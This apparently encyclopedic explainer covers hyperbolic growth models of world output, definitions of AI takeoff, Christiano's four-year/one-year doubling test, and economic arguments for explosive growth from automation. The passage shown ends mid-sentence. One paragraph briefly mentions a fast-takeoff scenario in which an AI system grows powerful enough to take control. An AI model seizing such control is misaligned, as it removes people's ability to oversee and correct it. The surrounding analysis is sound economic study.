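# Hyperbolic growth models of world output and AI takeoff speed

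## World output, growth rates and AI takeoff

A hyperbolic growth model of world output is an equation in which the world economy's percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The equation reaches infinite output at a finite date, which no real economy can do, so the date is not a forecast. Economists and AI researchers are interested in the equation because growth has sped up over the last ten thousand years and might start accelerating again if machines could do people's work. AI researchers call that possible acceleration a takeoff. They disagree a good deal about how fast it would be and whether it would have an identifiable beginning.

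### Measuring the world economy

Gross world product (GWP), also called world output, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the worldwide counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP).

Estimates of world growth depend on how each country's output is converted into a common currency. A haircut costs much less in India than in the United States, so converting Indian output into dollars at the market exchange rate makes it look small. Purchasing-power-parity (PPP) weights correct for this price difference and give poorer countries a larger share of the total. Because poorer countries have lately grown faster than rich ones, this raises the figure for world growth. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 2.9% with market exchange rates and 3.5% with PPP weights. Comparing a market-rate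 figure for one year with a PPP figure for a later year can therefore suggest an acceleration that did not happen.

The growth rate of any quantity is its yearly change divided by its current size. An economy of $100 trillion that adds $3 trillion in a year has grown by 3%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, and at a constant growth rate $g$ it is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

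For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by the percentage rate. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about two years and eight months at 30%.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, exponential growth adds the same percentage, and in super-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising. The table shows three imaginary economies that start at the same size and take 20 years to double for the first time.

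| Output, compared with the start | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | year 20 | year 20 | year 20 |
| 4 times | year 60 | year 40 | year 30 |
| 8 times | year 140 | year 60 | year 35 |
| 16 times | year 300 | year 80 | year 37.5 |

When each economy reaches 16 times its original size, the linear one is growing at only 0.3% a year, the exponential one is still growing at its initial 3.5%, and the faster-than-exponential one is growing at 40%. The doubling time of the faster-than-exponential economy has halved with every doubling, from 20 years to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If the halving never stopped, infinitely many doublings would occur before year 40, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Output can also grow super-exponentially and stay finite at every date. If successive doublings took 20 years, then a half of 20, a third of 20, a quarter of 20 and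 so on, the growth rate would still rise without limit, but the doubling times would add up to an infinite span.

### Growth today and the historical puzzle

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. In its October 2026 outlook, it forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Kurtenbach's Associated Press report *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At the 2025 rate output would double in 20 years, and at the 2026 rate in just under 23. In June, the World Bank forecast 2.9% for 2026 with countries weighted by purchasing power parity (PPP). Its headline forecast, at market exchange rates, was 2.5%, which the World Bank (2026) described as the slowest growth since the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 4 December, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for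 both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

Much of the movement in these numbers is related to oil, because conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices. The IMF's economists think the boom in AI investment is offsetting some of the economic damage. That boost comes from building and selling equipment, not from AI doing the economy's work. The OECD estimates that using AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people come to use it more widely and intensively. Adding the full 0.6 points to world growth of 3.3% would shorten the doubling time of world output from about 21 years to about 18.

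Growth of 3% a year is very fast compared with the distant past. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second just over 500. But in the most technologically advanced, highest-income countries, output per person has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years. Extrapolating the long record gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades, while extrapolating the recent one gives steady growth at about the current rate.

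Both trends can be true, partly because they concern different quantities. World output grows when people in frontier economies produce more each, when poorer countries catch up, and when the population grows. Until about 1800, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly all growth in world output came from population growth. Steady 2% annual growth in American incomes is therefore a different series from world output, and it doesn't refute the long acceleration. Davidson gives both trends some weight. He relies on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long-run record for longer horizons. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it is a compromise between two trends and doesn't explain why growth accelerated or why the acceleration stopped.

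### AGI and the two kinds of takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to substitute for human labour in nearly all economically useful work. A report on takeoff speeds from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defines AGI more narrowly, as a system that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Such a system might still be unable to lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed. This difference can matter a lot for an argument about total output, depending on how quickly good robots would follow.

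Both definitions refer to what the AI can do. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used a different term, "transformative AI", for AI that drives world output to grow at roughly 20 to 30% a year. This definition cannot help answer whether AI would accelerate growth, because any AI that failed to do so would not qualify, but it is suitable for some other purposes.

Takeoff is, loosely, AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length: a fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* remarks that people are usually vague about what would count as a takeoff having happened. The length of a takeoff can't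 be measured without a defined start and end.

The word "takeoff" is vague partly because it is used for two processes: a takeoff in capability, which is a rapid improvement in what AI systems can do, and a takeoff in world output, which is a rapid rise in the growth rate of GWP. Progress in capability may well cause growth in output, but the timing can differ by years, in either direction. An AI company could have a system that outperforms its entire research staff while growth in the rest of the economy is still held back by a lack of power stations, factories and permits. Or capability could stall while output kept accelerating for a decade as businesses learned to use the systems they already had. There is some sign of such a lag in 2026. According to OECD figures reported by Xinhua, fewer than 10% of people use AI intensively at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it have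 not yet reorganised their business around it.

Some people who expect a very fast takeoff in capability doubt that it would show up in economic statistics at all. In their scenario, world output grows at an ordinary pace until an AI system is powerful enough to take control, and after that people no longer compile GDP statistics. Even a good forecast of GWP therefore cannot settle this kind of disagreement.

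### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to tell slow takeoff from fast in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that the same should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. He expected takeoff to be slow in this sense.

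The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would meet the condition, even one in which output grew by 3% a year and then suddenly doubled in twelve months. Any four-year period containing those twelve months would also show a doubling.

The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling output in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, five or six times the rate of 2025 and 2026. Even in the postwar boom of the 1950s and 1960s, the world economy grew only about 5% a year. By Roodman's figures, world output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, a pace he calls unthinkable by medieval or ancient standards. In a slow takeoff, yearly output would grow in four years by as much as it has grown in all of history, and then grow even faster. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff that went from four-year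 to one-year doublings within a few years would be moderate.

The test measures how abrupt a takeoff is, which can be compared with past changes in growth. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of past world output for doublings more than four times as fast as any earlier one. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years after never having doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also found a probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because the doublings before it were already too short for it to meet this standard. The evidence is thin, because the estimates for such early millennia are sparse and AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong. But if the result is roughly right, a fast takeoff would be a sharper break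 from earlier growth than anything in the last 5,000 years.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and often nearly as useful. AI somewhat short of AGI should therefore arrive first and raise growth a great deal before AGI is built. On this view, AI has already transformed the world by the time AGI arrives, so a slow takeoff does not mean a longer wait for large changes.

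The objection Christiano took most seriously is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, but only humans have an economy. If an AI slightly weaker than AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would contribute very little, and growth might stay ordinary until AGI arrived. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make scientific progress, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. This reply has some force, but it shows only that developers have a reason to build useful intermediate systems. How much those systems add to world output depends on how much of the work still needs people.

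Growth can accelerate sharply and still count as a slow takeoff. Suppose the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Output would multiply by about 2.2 in the four years before the 100% year, so the takeoff would be slow, even though growth would go from normal to a doubling every year in five years. If the growth rate instead tripled each year, from 3.7% to 11%, 33% and 100%, output would rise by only about 60% in the preceding four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

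The faster-than-exponential economy in the table also has a slow takeoff. Its first four-year doubling runs from year 32 to year 36, before its first one-year doubling begins in year 38, two years before its output becomes infinite.

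## The hyperbolic growth equation and its parameters

In the imaginary economy whose doubling time kept halving, the growth rate doubled whenever output doubled. Every hyperbolic growth law has a pattern like this, although the factor by which growth rises with each doubling need not be two. With $x$ for output and $t$ for time, the law is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x^{1+B}, \qquad B>0.$$

The left-hand side is the amount that output gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by $x$ gives the growth rate $g$:

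$$g = r\,x^{B}.$$

The scale exponent $B$ determines how strongly the growth rate rises with output. Doubling output multiplies the growth rate by $2^B$, so the rate doubles if $B$ is 1 and rises by about 41% if $B$ is 0.5. The rate constant $r$ determines how fast an economy of a given size grows. Calculating a specific growth path also requires a starting output, $x_0$.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) traces the equation to a 1960 article by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who applied it to world population and projected that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They didn't use an exponential because it leaves out the effects of interaction between people. If two separate populations each grow by 3% a year, their total also grows by 3%, whether or not they interact. But people compete for land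 and copy each other's inventions, and the number of such interactions depends on how many people there are.

The same reasoning applies to output. Suppose the world economy, growing at 3% a year, split into two equal halves that never traded or exchanged ideas again. Each half would keep growing at 3% under an exponential law, but at only 2.1% under a hyperbolic law with $B = 0.5$, because each would be half the size. So the hyperbolic law describes a connected world as a whole, and it would be a mistake to apply it to countries one at a time.

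### Solving the equation

The first step is to collect everything involving output on one side and everything involving time on the other:

$$x^{-(1+B)}\,dx = r\,dt.$$

Integrating from time 0, when output is $x_0$, to time $t$, when it is $x$, gives

$$\frac{x_0^{-B} - x^{-B}}{B} = r\,t.$$

Multiplying by $B$ and rearranging,

$$x^{-B} = x_0^{-B} - B\,r\,t,$$

and raising both sides to the power $-1/B$ gives output as a function of time:

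$$x(t) = \left(x_0^{-B} - B\,r\,t\right)^{-1/B}.$$

The line before the last is the easiest one to understand. The quantity $x^{-B}$, which is small when output is large, falls by the same amount every year. If $B$ is 1, this quantity is just $1/x$. A steady decline has to reach zero eventually, and output becomes infinite when it does. This finite-time singularity comes at

$$t_s = \frac{x_0^{-B}}{B\,r}.$$

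It is often more convenient to count backwards from the singularity. Substituting $t_s$ into the solution gives

$$x(t) = \bigl(B\,r\,(t_s - t)\bigr)^{-1/B},$$

so for given $B$ and $r$, output depends only on the time left. Whenever the time left falls to a tenth of what it was, output is multiplied by $10^{1/B}$, which is 100 if $B$ is 0.5. On a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and time left, the path is a straight line. Roodman extends a line of this kind towards a singularity in 2047. World output on that line is $500 trillion with ten years left and $30.7 quadrillion with one year left, or 61 times as much, which corresponds to a $B$ of about 0.56.

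Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models believes in the infinite value they predict, and treats the singularity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, take a similar view. The change can come much earlier than the singularity. They fitted a singularity at about 2052, but population growth had already peaked around 1970, some 80 years before.

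### Values of B below, at and above zero

The equation still makes sense if $B$ is zero or negative, but growth is no longer hyperbolic. At $B = 0$ the growth rate is $r$ whatever the size of the economy, and output follows the exponential $x_0 e^{rt}$. If $B$ is negative, a larger economy grows more slowly in percentage terms. The bracket in the solution rises with time instead of falling, so output keeps increasing but is finite at every date.

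Ord lists the growth paths produced by many values of the exponent, which is $1+B$ in the notation used here. The table below adds each value's effect on the growth rate.

| $B$ | Growth rate after output doubles | Path of output in the long run | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | a quarter of what it was | proportional to the square root of time | no |
| −1 | half of what it was | proportional to time (linear) | no |
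| −0.5 | 29% lower | proportional to the square of time | no |
| 0 | unchanged | exponential | no |
| 0.5 | 41% higher | proportional to 1/(time left)² | yes |
| 1 | twice what it was | proportional to 1/(time left) | yes |
| 2 | four times what it was | proportional to 1/√(time left) | yes |

In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that the post concentrated on whether $B$ equals 1, when the important question was whether it is greater than 0. Any $B$ above zero does produce a singularity, but for a forecast about this century, the size of $B$ is as important as its sign. A very small $B$ makes hardly any difference on a human timescale. With $B = 0.01$ and growth of 3% today, the singularity would be more than 3,000 years away, and growth a century from now would be 3.1%, so no one could tell that path from an exponential.

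In this family of equations, growth that speeds up without limit always ends in a singularity, which is not true of super-exponential growth in general.

### How the units affect B and r

$B$ is dimensionless (it has no units). *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an entry in an essay contest on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, illustrates this with a thought experiment. If all of human history had run a thousand times faster, an economist would still estimate the same $B$ from it. The growth rate at every level of output, and therefore $r$, would be a thousand times larger. But $B$ depends only on the ratio of the growth rates after and before a doubling of output, which would be unchanged. The essay suggests that quite different self-improving systems might therefore share a value of $B$ even if some run much faster than others. That is possible, but a dimensionless number can still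 differ between systems, so someone would have to show that the feedback in the two systems is equally strong.

The rate constant is more awkward. The Metaculus essay describes it as setting the scale of time, and it does change if one measures time in seconds instead of years. But it also depends on the unit of output. Suppose that one unit of $x'$ equals $c$ units of $x$, so that $x = c\,x'$. Substituting this into the law gives

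$$c\,\frac{dx'}{dt} = r\,(c\,x')^{1+B},$$

and dividing by $c$ gives

$$\frac{dx'}{dt} = r'\,(x')^{1+B}, \qquad r' = r\,c^{B}.$$

The rate constant $r$ depends on the unit used to measure output. For a world economy of $100 trillion that grows by 3% a year, with $B = 0.5$, $r$ is 0.003 if output is measured in trillions of dollars, because 0.003 times the square root of 100 is 3%. If output is measured in billions, $r$ is about 0.000095. Two studies can therefore report very different rate constants for the same economy, and anyone who compares them has to convert the units first.

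Today's world output is an especially useful unit. Then $x_0 = 1$ and the growth rate today is $r \times 1^B = r$, so the rate constant is the growth rate that the law gives now. In the example it is 0.03 per year. The time to the singularity is the same in all three units.

### Three working results

The formula for $t_s$ contains both $x_0$ and $r$, neither of which means much by itself. But the current growth rate $g_0$ is $r\,x_0^B$, so the formula simplifies to

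$$t_s = \frac{1}{B\,r\,x_0^{B}} = \frac{1}{B\,g_0}.$$

The time to the singularity is $1/(Bg)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate. With $B = 0.5$ and growth of 3% a year, that is $1/(0.5 \times 0.03)$, or about 67 years.

Any moment on the path can serve as the starting point, so the same relation holds throughout. Turned round, it gives the growth rate when there is a time $T$ left:

$$g = \frac{1}{B\,T}.$$

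With $B = 0.5$, growth is 30% a year with 6.7 years left and 100% a year with 2 years left.

The last result concerns doubling times. For an economy of size $x$, the time left is $x^{-B}/(B\,r)$. Once the economy has reached $2x$, the time left is $2^{-B}$ times as long as it was. The doubling has used up the difference, so its length $D$ is

$$D = \left(1 - 2^{-B}\right)T,$$

where $T$ is the time left at the start of the doubling. Since $T$ shrinks by a factor of $2^{-B}$ with each doubling, so does $D$. For $B = 0.5$ each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 19.5 years, against 23 for an economy that stays at 3%.

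The next table shows this economy's later growth. It lists every second doubling of output because, with $B = 0.5$, the growth rate doubles each time output quadruples.

| Output, compared with today | Years from today | Growth rate | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3% | 19.5 years |
| 4 | 33.3 | 6% | 9.8 years |
| 16 | 50.0 | 12% | 4.9 years |
| 64 | 58.3 | 24% | 2.4 years |
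| 256 | 62.5 | 48% | 1.2 years |
| 1,024 | 64.6 | 96% | 0.6 years |

Half of the 67 years go by before growth reaches 6%, because growth on a hyperbola speeds up only because the economy has become larger. With $B = 0.5$, the economy has to become 100 times as large as it is today for growth to rise from 3% to 30%, and about 1,100 times as large for growth to reach 100%. With $B = 1$, growth would reach 30% when the economy was only ten times its present size. Unless $B$ is very large, 30% growth in an economy still close to its present size would therefore be a departure from the present curve.

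The growth rates in these formulas are instantaneous, and near the end they differ noticeably from growth over a full year. With two years left and a rate of 100% a year, output has grown by a factor of 2.25 over the previous twelve months and will grow by a factor of 4 over the next twelve. At today's rates the difference is too small to matter.

A larger $B$ brings the singularity closer, but growth is slower at any given number of years before it, so more of the acceleration happens near the end. If $B$ were 2, an economy growing at 3% would be 17 years from the singularity, and its growth would not reach 30% until 1.7 years before it.

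### How much the date depends on the inputs

The 67-year figure is based on a current growth rate of 3%. At the IMF's estimate of 3.5% for 2025, the singularity would be 57 years away, and at its 3.1% forecast for 2026, it would be 65 years away. An ordinary change in growth from one year to the next moves the date by about eight years, so there is little point in recalculating it every year.

A larger discrepancy appears in Roodman's results, which give a median date of 2047, measured from 2019, with a $B$ of about 0.55. A smooth hyperbola with that $B$ and 28 years left would be growing at 6.5% a year, about twice as fast as the actual economy. The comparison is only approximate because his model includes random shocks, but most of the gap arises because his date comes from a curve fitted to thousands of years of data, and output has lately been growing more slowly than that curve would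 suggest. The 67-year figure is instead based on the assumption that the economy is on a hyperbola now and that its current growth rate shows where on the hyperbola it is. The formula gives no basis for choosing between the two approaches.

The Metaculus essay applies the same arithmetic to 1 CE, when it assumes the world economy was growing by 0.1% a year. The singularity should then have arrived $1/(B \times 0.001)$, or $1000/B$, years later, which is around the year 1000 with $B = 1$ and around 500 with $B = 2$. Since no singularity occurred at either time, the essay concludes that it is difficult to argue for a $B$ above 1, even allowing for some randomness.

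This check is useful, but it sets only a loose limit on $B$. Taken literally, it rules out even $B = 0.5$, which puts the singularity in 2001. The data are also too poor to exclude growth of 0.05% in 1 CE instead of 0.1%, and at that rate all the waiting times double, so $B = 1$ gives 2001. The calculation shows that a high $B$ is hard to reconcile with two thousand years without a singularity, but it can't distinguish between moderate values.

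### Starting output and losses

Changing the starting output moves the whole path forwards or backwards in time. Johansen and Sornette note that mathematicians call such a singularity movable, because its date depends on the initial condition as well as the equation. If a catastrophe halved world output today but left $B$ and $r$ unchanged, growth would drop from 3% to 2.1% and the singularity would be 94 years away instead of 67. The economy would take 27 years to get back to its present size, then continue along its original path, 27 years late.

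This assumes that a smaller economy always recovers, which follows from a simplification in the law. Machines wear out and people die, so an economy has to produce something merely to stay the same size. Roodman allows for this with an additional term. If the economy loses a fixed fraction $d$ of its output each year, the growth rate becomes

$$g = r\,x^{B} - d.$$

Growth is now zero at a critical size, $(d/r)^{1/B}$. An economy above that size grows and eventually reaches a singularity, while one below it shrinks towards zero.

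Suppose that $B$ is 0.5 and that output grows by 5% a year before losses of 2%, for net growth of 3%. With today's output as the unit, $r$ is 0.05 and the critical size is 0.16, so a catastrophe that destroyed more than 84% of output would start a permanent decline. The singularity is about 51 years away, compared with 67 under the plain law with the same 3% growth, because the 5% rises with size while the 2% stays fixed. The rule $1/(B\,g_0)$ is exact only for the plain law. With losses it overstates the waiting time, here by nearly a third.

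### Christiano's doubling test on a pure hyperbola

These results make it possible to work out exactly how a hyperbola fares under the test in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which counts a takeoff as slow if a four-year doubling of world output finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. A doubling that lasts $D$ years begins when the time left is $D/(1-2^{-B})$. It ends when the time left is $2^{-B}$ times that, which is $D/(2^B-1)$. So the four-year doubling ends with

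$$\frac{4}{2^B - 1}$$

years left, and the one-year doubling begins with

$$\frac{1}{1-2^{-B}} = \frac{2^B}{2^B-1}$$

years left. The four-year doubling finishes first, or at the same moment, if the first of these is at least as large as the second. That requires $2^B \le 4$, or $B \le 2$.

With $B = 0.5$ the condition holds easily. The four-year doubling begins 13.7 years before the singularity and ends 9.7 years before it. Three more doublings follow, lasting 2.8, 2 and 1.4 years, and the one-year doubling begins 3.4 years before the singularity. In an economy now growing at 3%, the four-year doubling runs from year 53 to year 57, and the one-year doubling starts in year 63. At $B = 2$ the one-year doubling starts as soon as the four-year one ends. At $B = 3$ the two overlap and the takeoff is fast.

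Estimates of $B$ from long historical records are well below 2. Roodman finds 0.55 for world output, and he reports that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found 1.22 for population. With $B$ this low, a single unbroken hyperbola is a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though it heads for infinity. This fits Christiano's view, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, that AI is one more, faster step in the hyperbolic growth already under way. But he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more sudden takeoff.

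Only the ratio of the two doubling times matters in the calculation. The same condition, $B \le 2$, therefore determines whether an eight-year doubling finishes before a two-year doubling begins, and whether a forty-year doubling finishes before a ten-year one begins. On a pure hyperbola, these tests always give the same result. The results differed in some of the simulations behind the Metaculus essay, where an eight-year doubling preceded a two-year one more often than a four-year doubling preceded a one-year one. The author had not anticipated this difference, which is possible because AI gradually takes over more of the work in those simulations, changing the growth law.

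If $B$ is near 0.5, a fast takeoff requires a large change in the law or its parameters. Suppose growth has been steady at 3% and $r$ suddenly jumps while $B$ stays at 0.5. If the jump raised growth to 30%, the takeoff would still be slow, because output would double over the next two years, completing a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling began. For a fast takeoff, $r$ would have to jump about fourteenfold, immediately raising growth from 3% to 43%.

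The change could also be a new sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later about ten. He thought this was still unlikely to be a fast takeoff by his test, and a simple calculation supports him. If the automated sector starts very small and grows at a constant rate, while the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, takeoff is fast only if the automated sector more than triples every year, which means doubling about every seven months.

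## Why a larger economy can grow faster

The hyperbolic law does not explain why $B$ should be above zero. A large economy has already farmed its best land and made its easiest discoveries, which might be expected to slow its growth. The usual explanation in growth economics for a positive $B$ starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once.

If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can eat it, but any number of bakers can follow the same recipe at once. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason. If a country duplicated all its farms, factories and offices and staffed the copies with equally skilled people, output should double without any new inventions, because the copies can use the original designs. If the stock of ideas doubled as well, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

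Increasing returns speed up growth only if inputs increase when output does. Machines and buildings are accumulable inputs because a country can turn part of its output into more of them. It can't do this with land. People used to be accumulable too, because more output led to more people, but this is no longer the case.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technology describes a feedback loop. In a society near subsistence, extra food lets more children survive, so the population grows until income per person falls back to where it started. More people have more ideas, everyone can use those ideas, and output rises again.

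In the simplest version, each person is equally likely to think of something useful, so technology $A$ improves at a rate proportional to the population $N$, say $cN$. With land fixed, output is $A N^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1 because each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Output per person stays at subsistence, which makes $N^{1-\alpha}$ proportional to $A$. The population therefore grows at the rate

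$$g_N = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,N,$$

so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. That is hyperbolic growth with $B = 1$.

The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children, a demographic transition that Davidson dates to about 1880. Extra output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer produced more people. He argues that this is why growth in the leading economies soon stopped accelerating and settled at a roughly constant rate. The theory therefore explains both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth that followed. However, some economists think institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas.

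### Diminishing returns to research

Kremer's simplest loop assumes that ideas are as easy to find now as they ever were. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation without that assumption:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace of discovery. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much in a year, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see in the growth rate of technology:

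$$g_A = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, based on research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy. With $\beta = 3$, each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers can produce only an eighth as much growth. To keep technology improving by 1% a year, research effort has to grow by 3% a year.

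Rich countries managed this in the twentieth century by training more and more researchers. That can't continue indefinitely if the population stops growing, and Davidson concludes that stagnation this century is as plausible as explosive growth.

### The condition for a singularity

A small model shows what it would take to restart the loop. Let $K$ stand for all accumulable inputs together. Today that means machines and buildings, and it could one day include AI workers. Output is

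$$Y = A K^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is the share of accumulable inputs in production, which in competitive markets equals their share of income. The other inputs have the share $1-\gamma$ and stay fixed. The economy invests a constant fraction $s$ of its output in $K$, nothing wears out, and $K$ also does the research, so it takes the place of $L$ in the Jones equation. The two growth rates are then

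$$g_K = s\,A K^{\gamma-1}, \qquad g_A = \delta\,K^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

As $K$ grows, it has less and less of the fixed inputs to work with, which slows growth, while better technology speeds it up. Technology can keep improving at a constant rate as $K$ expands if $A$ rises in proportion to $K^{\lambda/\beta}$. Substituting this into the first equation makes $g_K$ proportional to $K^{\lambda/\beta+\gamma-1}$. Growth therefore speeds up with size if $\lambda/\beta + \gamma$ is greater than 1, or

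$$\lambda > \beta(1-\gamma).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the loop works only if the inputs that cannot be accumulated have a share below one third. Labour's share alone is well above that. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, it has averaged 65% of income in American private business since 1950 and was 58% in 2023. So the loop does not work now, but it could return if AI made it possible to accumulate labour.

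The same condition applies to the farming economy in Kremer's model, where land was the main fixed input. To meet it, land's share had to be below a third if ideas got harder to find as quickly then as they do now. That rate is estimated from modern American data, though, and may not apply to the Bronze Age.

The model also gives the value of $B$. On a hyperbola with time $T$ left, output grows at the rate $1/(BT)$. Suppose that $A$ and $K$ grow at the rates $a/T$ and $k/T$. Both rates are themselves rising at the rate $1/T$, so the equations for $g_K$ and $g_A$ require

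$$a - (1-\gamma)k = 1, \qquad \lambda k - \beta a = 1.$$

Solving these gives $k = (1+\beta)/(\lambda-\beta(1-\gamma))$. Output grows at $(a+\gamma k)/T$, which equals $(1+k)/T$, and therefore

$$B = \frac{1}{1+k} = \frac{\lambda-\beta(1-\gamma)}{1+\lambda+\beta\gamma}.$$

If everything is accumulable, $\gamma$ is 1 and $B$ is $\lambda/(1+\lambda+\beta)$, or 0.2 with these numbers. The table gives other cases.

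| Share of inputs that cannot be accumulated | $B$ | Growth rate after output doubles | Rise in output needed for growth to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.25 | 16% lower | never happens |
| one third | 0 | unchanged | never happens |
| 20% | 0.09 | 7% higher | 100 billion times |
| 10% | 0.15 | 11% higher | 5 million times |
| 0% | 0.2 | 15% higher | 100,000 times |

The 60% row is roughly what today's economy would be with a fixed population. Actual growth has held up better because the numbers of workers and researchers kept rising.

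Even with full automation, $B$ is well below Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55. At this lower value, an economy growing at 3% would be 167 years from the singularity. So restoring the loop would not bring 30% growth within a few decades unless automation also raised the growth rate sharply at the start.

The exact figure depends on how research is funded. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that a share of output pays for it, which raises $B$ at full automation to 0.25. The threshold is the same, and with their estimate of 0.32 for $\lambda/\beta$, the share of accumulable inputs must exceed 68%.

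### The case for explosive growth

Economists in this debate generally use "explosive growth" to mean growth of world output above 30% a year. Davidson mainly argues that AI systems could replace people in the old loop, so that more ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He adds that many models designed to explain steady modern growth also predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very well for labour. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gives a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

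In the most recent survey of economists Davidson could find, every respondent was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown them twentieth-century growth rates and hadn't mentioned AI, and the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, so I would not read the survey as a considered rejection of the argument for accelerating growth.

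Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that the outcome depends on which work AI takes over. If machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at its own steady pace, growth rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. If machines do all the research while only people produce goods, $\gamma$ is 0 and a singularity requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$, which rules it out when $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. Partial automation of both production and research can also lead to a singularity. Under their condition, if machines do the same share of tasks in each, the threshold is three quarters, again with $\beta = 3$. The published proof of this result contained an error, but Philip Trammell has since supplied a correct one.

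Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how growth could jump at the start without new ideas. If a company can buy an AI worker as it buys a machine, the workforce can grow as fast as investment allows. They estimate that the computing needed to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by about 30% a year. This growth is exponential, not hyperbolic, because technology does not improve. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the same formula would give 6%. The cost estimate leaves out robot bodies and the effect of huge demand on chip prices, though hardware has also been getting cheaper.

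Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, rating five as "unlikely" (10 to 33%) and four as "very unlikely" (1 to 10%) to prevent explosive growth. If the objections were independent, taking the middle of each range would leave only about a one in four chance of explosive growth. They put the chance at about even, given AI that can do nearly all work, because they think the objections are correlated. If AI easily gets around one bottleneck, it probably gets around others too. Much of their optimism therefore depends on this correlation, which they argue for but do not measure.

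Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a singularity by another route. In their model, work generates data, data makes machines better at the task that produced it, and firms automate more tasks as machines improve. With a fixed stock of capital this process is slow, and people keep a long tail of tasks. But if firms can also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The reason is that the productivity of capital rises with some power $\omega$ of output, so growth is at least

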